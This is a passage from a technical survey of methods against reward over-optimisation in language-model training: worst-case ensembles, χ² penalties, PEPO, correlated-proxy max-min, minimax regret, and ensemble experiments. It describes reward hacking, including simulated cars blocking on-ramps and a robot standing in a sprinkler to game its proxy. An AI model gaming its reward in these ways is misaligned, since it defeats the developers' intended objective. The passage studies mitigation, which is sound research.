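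The guarantee also does not rule out over-optimisation. Suppose that a checkpoint has a true value of 3 and a pessimistic value of 1, and that both values are 2 by the end of training. The pessimistic value, which is the score used in training, has risen while the true value has fallen, yet every premise holds. The bound only limits the size of the fall, here to 2, the amount by which r_min underestimates the true value of the checkpoint's responses.

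If all the reward models overrate the same response, the bound must again include the average of r_min − r* over the trained policy's responses. Such a response can matter even if it was rare before training. At β = 0.2, a shared overestimate of three points multiplies a response's odds by about 3.3 million, enough to turn a one-in-a-million response into the usual one if the alternatives are equally good and accurately scored.

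The per-policy minimum needs a different first premise, which is that for every policy, some reward function in the set does not overrate that policy's average reward. This premise does not follow from the one about single responses. In the earlier example of the long-winded and flattering answers, each answer got a correct score from one of the two reward models, but both models overrated the even mix by two points. The premise about policies holds if the set contains the true reward.

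All of this also assumes that a true reward exists. Annotators might prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, which no reward function can represent. In such cases, theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparison. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find such a policy from data that cover only that policy, even with unlimited comparisons and only two possible patterns of preference to distinguish.

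### Guarding against a whole class of rewards

Liu and colleagues obtain the first premise by assuming that the true reward belongs to the class from which the opponent in their max-min problem chooses. With N comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, their theorem bounds the shortfall in true reward, without a KL penalty, by

(1/√N) · [ 0.61 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where ι grows slowly with the richness of the class. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, but the constants are large. At R = 5, the factor (1 + e^R)² alone is about 22,000.

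The coefficient C in this bound depends on the class of rewards. Each reward function in the class has an average error on the rival's responses, relative to a baseline policy, and a root-mean-square error on the data. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. It can be much smaller than a coefficient based on probabilities. For example, if the class contained only rewards that depend on length, data with varied lengths would cover every policy, including policies whose exact responses never appear in the data.

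The data must cover the baseline policy, which is easy to ensure because the preferred responses in the data can serve as the baseline. The convexity condition for exchanging the maximum and the minimum is harder to meet. Without it, the theorem does not extend to the practical version, which adds an imitation loss to DPO.

The example with four responses shows why. With just the two rewards in the class and β = 0.1, the original max-min problem has a good solution, which gives A 83 per cent of the time, B and C 8 per cent each, and averages 0.50 in true reward. When the maximum and minimum are exchanged, training instead produces the best policy for one of the two rewards. If that reward is the wrong one, the policy gives C 94 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the combined loss fails in this way, and they consider convexity unrealistic for language models.

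In tests on two chat models with about 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the imitation loss kept the probability of preferred responses much higher than DPO did. The gain in quality was less clear. GPT-4 preferred the models trained with this loss to the DPO models in 56 and 54 per cent of comparisons, but with 150 comparisons per model, the standard error is about 4 points. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, length-adjusted win rates were 23.3 per cent against 21.2 for DPO with one model, and 15.5 against 15.4 with the other.

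### A penalty that grows with poor coverage

Huang and colleagues make the policy cautious without taking a minimum over rewards. They add a second penalty to the KL penalty, based on the χ² divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E over π_ref of [ (π/π_ref − 1)² ]

If the reference policy produced the data, the divergence D equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so the penalty βD directly measures how poorly the data cover the policy. Suppose the learned reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the data. Up to a constant factor, overrated responses can inflate a policy's score by at most ε√(1 + D), while the penalty subtracts βD. The difference is at most ε + ε²/(4β) for any policy that training produces, which limits in advance the harm from the policy's own overrated responses.

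The KL penalty is too weak to do this because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows training to make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as before. The χ² penalty limits the increase to a factor of roughly 11. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref).

In the example with four responses, a developer who trains on the wrong reward with the χ² penalty and β = 0.1 gets a policy that gives A 72 per cent of the time and C 26 per cent. Its average true reward is 0.36, compared with 0.03 under the KL penalty alone. Much of this difference comes from the choice of β, since the KL penalty alone reaches 0.34 when β is about 0.55, and the χ² penalty reaches at most 0.37. But Huang and colleagues prove with a more elaborate example that, in general, no choice of β gives DPO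 a comparable guarantee.

They also tested both methods by training a language model with 1 billion parameters to write summaries. GPT-4o compared the results with baseline summaries.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with the χ² penalty | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
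| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one pass, the two methods are statistically indistinguishable. The χ² penalty helps by limiting the damage from a poor choice of β or too much training, though at β = 0.05 the win rate with the penalty also falls by the fourth pass.

The theorem requires that the responses annotators compared came from the reference policy. Its bound grows with √C(π), where C(π) is the rival policy's coverage, if the developer sets β to suit that coverage, and with C(π) otherwise. The developer normally doesn't know the rival's coverage.

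### An ensemble of policies

Developers often use comparisons between responses from other companies' models, whose probabilities they cannot see. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO).

1. Split the comparisons into L disjoint subsets of equal size.
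2. Train one policy on each subset with a variant of DPO that shades down the estimated chance that one response beats another. The policies share a base model and differ only in a small set of added weights.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it.
4. To sample from this distribution, draft a response from one of the policies and accept it with probability (lowest probability)/(that policy's probability). If the draft fails, try again.

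The third step is a form of the per-response minimum. Each policy π_ℓ implies a reward of β · log(π_ℓ/π_ref). Taking the lowest probability that any of the policies gives each response, then normalising, produces the best policy for the lowest implied reward with a KL penalty. The choice of zero point for each reward matters here too. In the theoretical version, each policy's implied reward is measured from its own average over responses to the same prompt in the other subsets.

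Sampling can require many drafts, as the example of the long-winded and flattering answers shows. Suppose the reference policy gives the sound answer and the two bad ones equal probability, each of two policies overrates a different bad answer by four points, and β = 1. One policy then gives the long-winded answer 94 per cent of the time, the other gives the flattering answer equally often, and both give the sound answer about 5 per cent of the time. The normalised minimum gives the sound answer 58 per cent of the time. However, the lowest probabilities for the three answers add up to only 0.081, so the sampler needs about 12 drafts for each answer it accepts. Lowering β to 0.5 raises the sound answer's share to 79 per cent, but also raises the number of drafts to about 318. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could answer "I do not know" when too many drafts fail.

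The disjoint subsets are there to make the first premise likely. For each pair of responses, the proof estimates the chance that a beats b as a's wins divided by the number of comparisons plus two. This estimate has at least about a 25 per cent chance of being no higher than the truth. Because the subsets are independent, the chance that all L estimates are too high is at most e^(−2L/7). For the premise to hold for every prompt and pair at once, with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

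L ≥ 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ)

where |X| is the number of prompts and |A| the number of responses. With one prompt, 20 responses and δ = 0.05, that means 32 policies, and with a thousand of each it means 84. More policies than necessary do harm, since each then learns from less data. In a simulation with 20 responses, three policies learned fastest.

One step of this proof does not work as written. Suppose a has won three of four comparisons with b. The formula puts a's chance of winning at 3/6, which corresponds to equal rewards, and b's chance at 1/6, which puts b's reward 1.6 points below a's. A single policy implies only one difference between the two rewards, so it cannot match both of these. A February 2026 version of the paper addresses the conflict by allowing for ties, so that the two chances need not add up to one, and by subtracting a further penalty from the reward.

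The theorem itself states that with N comparisons, the shortfall against any rival π is at most of the order of

√( C(π) · e^R · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N )

ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of R. It holds for every β and requires no knowledge of how the data arose. But it covers only the tabular case, which has a finite list of prompts and responses and no generalisation from one to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the bound has no numerical meaning for language models.

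| Method | Source of caution | What the developer must know about the data | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Worst reward in a class | A baseline policy that the data cover | A convex class, for the practical version |
| Huang and colleagues | χ² penalty | That the reference policy produced the responses | The policy class can represent the ideal regularised policy |
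| Barla and colleagues | Lowest probability among several policies | Nothing | The tabular case |

A simulation by Barla and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether the reference policy matches the data. It has three responses with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, and the best one makes up 93 per cent of the data. When the reference policy matches the data, PEPO and the χ² penalty both do better than DPO. In a second run, the reference policy gives one of the inferior responses 99.95 per cent of the time and the best response only 0.025 per cent. With β = 0.001, switching entirely to the best response would incur a χ² penalty of about 2 points for a gain of half a point, so the χ² method stays with the inferior response. PEPO still finds the best one, because its pessimism depends on disagreement between policies trained on the data, not on distance from the reference policy.

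Barla and colleagues also trained four language models, two with 7 billion parameters, one with 8 billion and one with 34 billion. The training comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses by many models, including GPT-4. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then compared each trained model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the same model before training. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then fell considerably, while PEPO's stayed higher throughout, including at 34 billion parameters. On two of the models, PEPO's best win rates were 76.1 and 87.2 per cent, higher than those of DPO, the χ² penalty and DPO with an imitation loss. All the runs used the same random seed, so the reported errors do not include variation between training runs.

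These experiments depart from the theory. They used two to four policies, and with four, the proof's guarantee for even a single pair is only 68 per cent. Sampling from the true minimum was also impractical, because as training went on, the policies disagreed more, the acceptance rate fell towards zero, and the sampler kept reaching its limit of about 16 drafts. One evaluation took around 80 hours.

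Barla and colleagues therefore tried two rules that take less computation. The first replaces the lowest probability with the mean minus 0.1 standard deviations and needs about 1.2 drafts per answer. The second takes the lowest probability for each token separately, then renormalises. It rejects no drafts, which cut the evaluation to 1.25 hours. The win rates for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

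| Rule | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 72.7% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Minimum for each token | 67.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |

The better results come from a rule close to plain averaging. To keep the guarantee with L policies, the developer would have to subtract √(L − 1) standard deviations from the average, or about 1.7 with four policies. The better results are therefore evidence for combining several policies, but not for taking the minimum.

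The token-by-token rule, which Barla and colleagues used for most of their large experiments, can entirely miss disagreement that comes later in a response. They argue that this rule is more pessimistic than the minimum over whole responses, because the sum of each token's lowest value is never above the lowest total for the whole response. Renormalising after each token removes part of this pessimism. Suppose two policies each start a response with "yes" or "no" equally often. After "yes" they agree on what follows, but after "no" each favours a different one of two continuations and gives it 90 per cent of the time. The minimum over whole responses starts with "yes" 83 per cent of the time, so it mostly avoids the disagreement. The token-by-token rule starts with "yes" only half the time, because the policies agree on the first word.

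## Choosing the set of rewards and the degree of pessimism

The worst-case guarantee requires at least one reward in the set that does not overrate the policy. A wider set is more likely to contain one, but it also makes the policy more cautious. The developer has to decide which rewards to include and how much weight to give the lowest score.

### Sets built from trained models and from data

An ensemble is the easiest set to build, because the developer only has to train and run a handful of reward models. But this procedure doesn't ensure that the models represent the full range of rewards that the annotators' comparisons allow. For example, five models trained from the same base model on the same data may give similar scores to a kind of response that no annotator judged.

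Theorists more often use a confidence set, which contains every reward function that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. In the notation of *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), the set is

{ r : ℓ(r, D) ≤ ℓ(r_best, D) + δ }

where ℓ(r, D) is the loss of reward r on the data D. Suppose response a beat response b in 75 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting lead for a is 1.10 points, and with a total loss and δ = 2 the set allows any lead from 0.65 to 1.58. The set is widest where data are missing, because a response that nobody compared can have any score that the class of functions permits. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* also shows that letting an opponent choose any reward but charging it for a poor fit, as Liu, Lu and colleagues do, amounts to using a confidence set whose width δ varies with the policy.

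The worst case has a simple form if each reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, with weights θ. The set is then an ellipsoid of radius Γ around the fitted weights θ̂. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses a set of this kind that contains the true weights with a chosen probability. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) takes the minimum for the policy as a whole, relative to the reference policy. If v is the difference between the two policies' average features, the worst case works out as

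θ̂ · v − Γ · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each feature. If the comparisons contain 100 times as much variation in length as in politeness, and the two are uncorrelated, the deduction for a unit change in politeness is ten times the deduction for a unit change in length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to single responses. It calculates Σ from the model's responses before reward training, so a response with more unusual features loses more reward.

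### Rewards correlated with a proxy

Some developers have no comparisons, only a proxy, meaning any learned or hand-written reward that stands in for the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of a correlated proxy on how people choose proxies. A traffic planner might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles, because among human drivers higher speeds go with shorter journeys. A proxy is correlated at level ρ (r in the paper) if its correlation with the true reward is ρ > 0 over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, here human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In simulated traffic, cars trained on average speed blocked the on-ramps, so the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps stood still.

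This definition is narrower than over-optimisation. If the true reward climbs from 0 to 3 during training and then falls to 1, the policy is over-optimised but has not hacked its reward.

The correlation holds only for behaviour that the base policy shows, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalise departures from that behaviour. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), applies a χ² penalty to the policy's occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot answering single prompts, the occupancy measure is the distribution of its responses. Over longer tasks, small changes in each action can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a KL penalty on the doses left the true reward at −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600, because slightly low doses eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy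 range. With the χ² penalty on occupancy, the true reward was −47,600.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) replace the penalty with an explicit worst case. They consider every reward R that, under the reference policy, has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ with the proxy, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case average reward over this set. Fixing the mean and standard deviation does not affect which policy is best.

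Write p for the policy's average proxy score, after rescaling the proxy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The worst case is then

ρ · p − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − p²)

where χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy, twice the quantity that Huang and colleagues use. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation guarantees. To see where the second comes from, split R into ρ times the proxy and √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The opponent can choose only the remainder. The policy's movement away from the reference has total squared size χ², of which p² lies in the direction of the proxy. The opponent does most damage by pointing the remainder directly against the rest of the movement, which has size √(χ² − p²).

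Suppose the reference policy gives four responses equally often, the proxy scores A and B at +1 and C and D at −1, and ρ = 0.6. A policy that gives A and B equally often has p = 1 and χ² = 1, so its guaranteed gain is 0.6. A policy that always gives A also has p = 1, but its χ² is 3, so its worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × √2 = −0.53. The opponent achieves this with rewards of −0.53 for A, 1.73 for B and −0.6 for C and D, which satisfy all three conditions. The minimum is taken separately for each policy, so hedging between A and B helps, as it did for the salesman with a coin.

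ORPO is based on a looser lower bound on the exact worst case, (p − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²)/ρ. For the policy that alternates between A and B, this bound is only 0.33.

### Where the reference policy never goes

All three conditions on R are averages over the reference policy's behaviour. An action that the reference policy never takes contributes nothing to these averages, so the opponent can give it an arbitrarily low reward, and the worst case for a policy that takes it has no lower limit. The conditions do limit the rewards of rare actions, but only loosely. If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 times, the unit standard deviation still lets the opponent score it almost 100 points below average. A policy that takes it once in a hundred times can then lose about a point on average.

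Both methods need the ratio π/π_ref, which they estimate with a classifier trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that ORPO's classifier received too little training, so ORPO's policies still visited some situations that the reference policy had not. They trained their own classifier for longer.

### Five environments

The comparison covers traffic control, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, insulin treatment, a chatbot and a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. Each has a proxy reward with a known flaw. The pandemic proxy leaves out political costs, the insulin proxy measures money instead of health, and the tomato proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered to the robot. The chatbot's proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion serves as the true reward. True rewards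 below are in each environment's own units. Worst cases are in standard deviations and exclude behaviour that the classifier or a sample showed to be outside the reference policy's range.

| Environment | ρ in training | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
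| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The max-min policies were trained for the worst case and do better on it in every environment. ORPO earns more true reward in traffic, the chatbot and the tomato grid. However, its settings came from a search that used the true reward, which no developer could do in practice, while the max-min settings were chosen on worst-case performance alone. When Liu, Sun and Zheng gave ORPO the longer classifier training, its true reward was −799 in traffic, 7.96 in the tomato grid and close to the max-min results for the pandemic and insulin. With equally good classifiers, the max-min objective therefore loses no true reward in these four environments. In the chatbot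 environment, an ensemble of reward models reached 16.12, below both methods.

The reference policy has a worst case of 0, because p = 0 and χ² = 0. Every trained policy in the table has a worst case below 0, so by the max-min criterion each is worse than no training. A perfect optimiser would never end below 0, so training did not fully solve the max-min problem. The true reward usually rose anyway, because it was much less adverse than the worst reward in the set.

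A narrower set gives a more useful guarantee. In a second method, Liu, Sun and Zheng let the opponent choose only non-negative weights on the proxy's features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The worst case within this set was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic. The true rewards, −675 and −9.9, were also better than those of the general max-min policies. The guarantee depends on having the right features. When the opponent could instead weight the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacks, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

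A lower correlation ρ makes the optimisation more cautious because it leaves the opponent more freedom. For any policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst case at a low ρ is also a valid bound at every higher ρ, so underestimating ρ is safe in theory. In training, however, both low and high values could give poor results. In the tomato grid, where the reference policy earns 5.96, max-min training earned 0.13 at ρ = 0.1, 8.24 at 0.4 and 0.37 at 0.9. In traffic, only ρ = 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy.

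One way to choose ρ is to obtain the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and compute the correlation. With 100 such labels and a sample correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. In the tomato grid, that range includes values of ρ that led to rewards between 6.65 and 8.24.

### Between the mean and the minimum

Once the set is fixed, a developer can still choose how pessimistic to be. The soft minimum of Hahami and colleagues covers the whole range with one number. Suppose K reward models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K. An opponent may shift weight towards the low scorers but pays β times the KL divergence between its weights q and equal weights. The response's reward is the least that the opponent can achieve:

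min over q of [ Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ + β · Σᵢ qᵢ log(K·qᵢ) ]

Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the weights summing to 1, gives qᵢ ∝ exp(−rᵢ/β). This is the exact solution for a trained policy with the sign of the reward reversed. With these weights, rᵢ + β · log(K·qᵢ) is the same for every i, and the minimum equals

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the plain average over the models. When β is very large, the opponent cannot afford to move and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. In between, the soft minimum lies at most β · log K above the minimum. This β need not equal the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, although Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity.

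For large β, the soft minimum is close to

mean − variance/(2β)

which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution. This is the variance rule that Coste and colleagues tested, with the size of the deduction now derived from β. Suppose eight models give a response 1 and two give it −1, so the variance is 0.64.

| Rule | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Soft minimum | 0.18 | −0.84 |
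| Variance rule | 0.28 | −2.6 |
| Minimum | −1 | −1 |

At β = 1, the opponent raises the two low scorers' share of the weight from 20 to 65 per cent. At β = 0.1, it gives them almost everything. The variance rule falls below every model's score once β is less than 0.2, and no weighting of the ten scores could justify such a result. (If the variance is computed by dividing by K − 1, as Hahami and colleagues do, the two entries become 0.24 and −2.96.)

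The variance rule can also lower a response's reward when one model's score for it rises. If ten models all give a response 0, its reward is 0. If one of them then gives it 2 instead, the mean rises to 0.2 but the variance rises to 0.36, and at β = 0.1 the reward drops to −1.6. Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions rule this out, because they don't let the reward fall unless at least one model's score falls. The mean, the minimum and the soft minimum never fall when one model's score rises.

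Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because at low β the soft minimum depends heavily on one or two outlying scores. But the variance is also hard to estimate from so few models, and with five the typical error is about 71 per cent. Disagreement between the models is useful only to the extent that it correlates with their errors.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) offers a simpler compromise, which adds λ times the policy's value under one main reward model to (1 − λ) times its worst-case value. The weight on the worst case is fixed, whereas the soft minimum increases that weight as the scores move further apart.

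### The case against the pure minimum

The minimum uses only the lowest score, so a single faulty model can rule out a good response. Suppose nine models give a response 2, and a tenth gives it −1 because it contains a table. The minimum ranks this response below a dull one that all ten score at 0. The soft minimum at β = 1 is 0.93, which ranks it above the dull one. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such a conservative rule sometimes reduces performance.

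Taking the minimum score becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If the models' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest of 5 scores averages 1.16σ below the truth, the lowest of 10 averages 1.54σ below, and the lowest of 100 averages 2.51σ below. Adding models therefore increases the penalty for disagreement even though the scores are no more spread out. The mean and the variance rule, by contrast, converge as the ensemble grows.

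If the set of rewards is wide enough, worst-case optimisation can favour staying close to the reference policy. When every reward is measured relative to that policy, the policy itself scores 0 under all of them. Any change that lowers even one reward in the set has a worst-case score below 0. Worst-case optimisation may therefore give up a large improvement to avoid a tiny possible loss.

Minimax regret is an alternative rule meant to avoid this. A policy's regret under a reward model is the best average score any policy could get from that model, minus the policy's own average score. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the reward models is smallest. Suppose two reward models both give response A a score of 0.1, but the first gives response B a score of 1 and the second gives it 0.

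| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lowest score | Regret, model 1 | Regret, model 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Max-min chooses A, which improves the worst case by a tenth of a point but risks forgoing nine tenths. Minimax regret chooses B. If the policy can randomise between the two responses, minimax regret gives B 90 per cent of the time, with a largest regret of 0.09. Another advantage of minimax regret is that adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt does not change the regret, so the models need a common unit but not a common zero point.

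*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023) uses minimax regret to learn from an expert's demonstrations. The set contains the rewards under which the expert does nearly as well as possible. The method trains one policy to keep its regret low while searching the set for the reward that makes that regret largest. It trains a second policy on that reward to show how much was achievable. In a small example, the task is to reach each of two places with a probability of at least one half. The reward that best fits the demonstrations depends on only one of the places, and the policy trained on it reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. Minimax regret over a wide enough set produces a policy that meets the requirement for both places.

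The width of the set matters here too. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the learned policy is acceptable if both the set contains rewards that reliably separate success from failure and some policy has low regret under every reward in the set, including the misleading ones. If the set is too wide, no policy does well under all of its rewards, so they suggest starting with a narrow set and widening it if the results are poor. Their experiments compare minimax regret with training on a single reward, not with max-min, so the results don't show whether minimax regret or max-min is better.

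Regret has a serious weakness for a developer worried about over-optimisation. It compares the policy's score under each model with the best score available under that model, and a faulty model may give its best score to a response that exploits the fault. If the table also included a nonsense response C, which the first model scores at −5 and the second wrongly scores at 2, the largest regrets would become 1.9 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. Minimax regret would then switch from B to A because of an error in scoring C, which it does not choose. Max-min would still choose A. In the earlier example of the sound, long-winded and flattering answers, minimax regret even prefers an equal mix of the two bad answers (largest regret 2) to the sound one (3).

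### When caution is worth its price

The best argument for the minimum is that training seeks out responses whose scores are too high and abandons those whose scores are too low. If a faulty model's low score rules out one good response, the policy can often give another instead. But as Coste and colleagues point out, the mean does not stop a policy from exploiting a single model that overrates a response. If nine models correctly give a response 0 and the tenth gives it 20, the mean is 2 and the minimum is 0. The soft minimum at β = 1 is about 0.11, and it would stay there however high the tenth score went. The argument is weaker when the faulty model underrates a whole kind of response, such as every answer that contains code, because the policy then has no good substitute.

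The size of the possible harm also matters. If the second model's score for B is −10 instead of 0, and C is left out, B has a largest regret of 10.1, so minimax regret selects A, as max-min does. If the second model is right with probability q, B is worth 1 − 11q on average, which is less than A's 0.1 whenever q exceeds about 8 per cent. Giving a dissenting model a veto can therefore be justified even when that model is usually wrong, if ignoring it could be disastrous. Hahami and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, that the pure minimum suits a developer who expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. For everyday failings such as padding, a milder rule will usually lose less.

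### Errors about one value, or different people's values

So far, the rewards in the set have all been estimates of a single true reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min rule to rewards that represent different groups of people. It maximises the lowest average reward that any group receives, minus a KL penalty, following the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as it can for its worst-off members. To find the groups, it assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

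A single reward model neglects small groups. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 playing the annotators. A reward model trained on equal numbers from two groups predicted their choices with 67 and 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three such pairs of groups and compared it with the same model before training. Judged by the minority's preferences, policies trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data won 45 to 46 per cent of comparisons, and max-min policies won 56 to 60 per cent. However, the max-min runs appear to have used evenly split annotators, and policies trained with a single reward model on an even split won 52 to 54 per cent. With only 50 test prompts, each figure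 has a standard error of about 7 points, so much of the remaining difference could be chance.

The formula is the same as the per-policy minimum over an ensemble, but it needs a different justification. In the example of the long-winded and flattering answers, alternating between the two is a fair compromise if the reward models represent two groups who each really value a different answer at 4 and the other at 0. If the 4s are errors, alternating gives everybody worthless answers. Hedging is therefore a reason to use the per-policy minimum when the set represents people, but a reason against it when the set represents mistakes.

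More comparisons should reduce disagreement that comes from error, but not disagreement between people who want different things. A developer can also discount a reward model that is probably wrong, but discounting a group because it is small would defeat the purpose of an egalitarian rule. Setting a common zero point for several estimates of one reward is a technical matter, but deciding which group is worse off requires comparing the groups' satisfaction, which choices between pairs of responses cannot show. The objective of Chakraborty and colleagues compares the groups' raw average scores, so its result depends partly on each model's arbitrary zero point.

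*MPO* (2025) adds two practical objections, that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive. Each group's reward model also has errors, so a developer who wants to be both fair and cautious would need to train several reward models for every group, use them to make a cautious estimate of that group's reward, and then take the minimum across groups.

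## Experiments on worst-case training against ensembles

Only experiments can show how often at least one reward model in a real ensemble does not overrate the responses that training favours. Most of these experiments follow the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues.

### The first systematic test

In October 2023 Coste and colleagues published the first systematic study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in language models. Their models are tiny by today's standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have borrowed their rules and much of their set-up.

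The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion, and an earlier project had trained it on human preferences. Coste and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes (7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters) on pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. An ensemble usually contained five reward models of one size, which all started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. Since human annotators disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons, the team also prepared a version of the data with 25 per cent of the labels wrong.

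The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats from the reference policy. With clean labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule all avoided over-optimisation and scored up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the advantage grew to about 75 per cent (the abstract gives 70), but the mean over-optimised while the minimum and the variance rule still did not. So with clean labels the benefit came from combining several models under any of the three rules, and pessimism made a difference only when the labels were noisy.

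Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it can make almost any response common, whereas best-of-n can only pick from responses that the reference policy sometimes gives. Coste and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced over-optimisation and ended with higher gold scores than the mean or a single model, but the gold score still fell. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping the fall required a weight of 0.2, which removed much of the gain.

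A penalty weight of 0.01 is very small. In the exact solution for a trained policy, if the reward model overrates a response by one point, the odds of that response are multiplied by 148 at a weight of 0.2 and by e¹⁰⁰ at 0.01. The small penalty could hardly have restrained a policy trained to convergence, so the ensemble and the limited number of training steps must have provided most of the restraint.

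The disagreement between the five models supports this reading. Training a policy on the mean almost tripled the variance of the models' scores with clean labels and increased it about 2.5 times with noisy ones. The policy had moved towards responses that some models scored much higher than others did. Under the variance rule with noisy labels, disagreement rose by only about 20 per cent.

Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model helped little. Ensembles also kept their advantage over a single model with more data and with larger reward models, including 1.3-billion-parameter models nearly as large as the policy.

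### What a gold model can hide

In these experiments, "no over-optimisation" means only that the score given by the gold reward model did not fall. The gold model is also learned, and if it overrates confident padding as the smaller models do, a policy that pads its answers will look like a success.

The wrong labels were also random, which made them less harmful than real annotators' mistakes. An annotator who favours long answers, for example, errs in the same direction every time. With random errors, the better response still wins 75 per cent of its comparisons, so a reward model that fits the noisy labels perfectly ranks every pair correctly. The errors make the scores less precise but don't bias them towards any kind of response.

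Coste and colleagues showed that the errors of small reward models differ enough between seeds for taking the ensemble's minimum reward to help. Their five models shared pretraining and data, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors common to all five. Eisenstein and colleagues examined such shared errors at about the same time.

For their main PPO results, the team chose each method's KL penalty by its final gold score, which a developer who cannot compute the true reward could not do. With noisy labels, the best weight was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the other methods.

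### Three heads on one model

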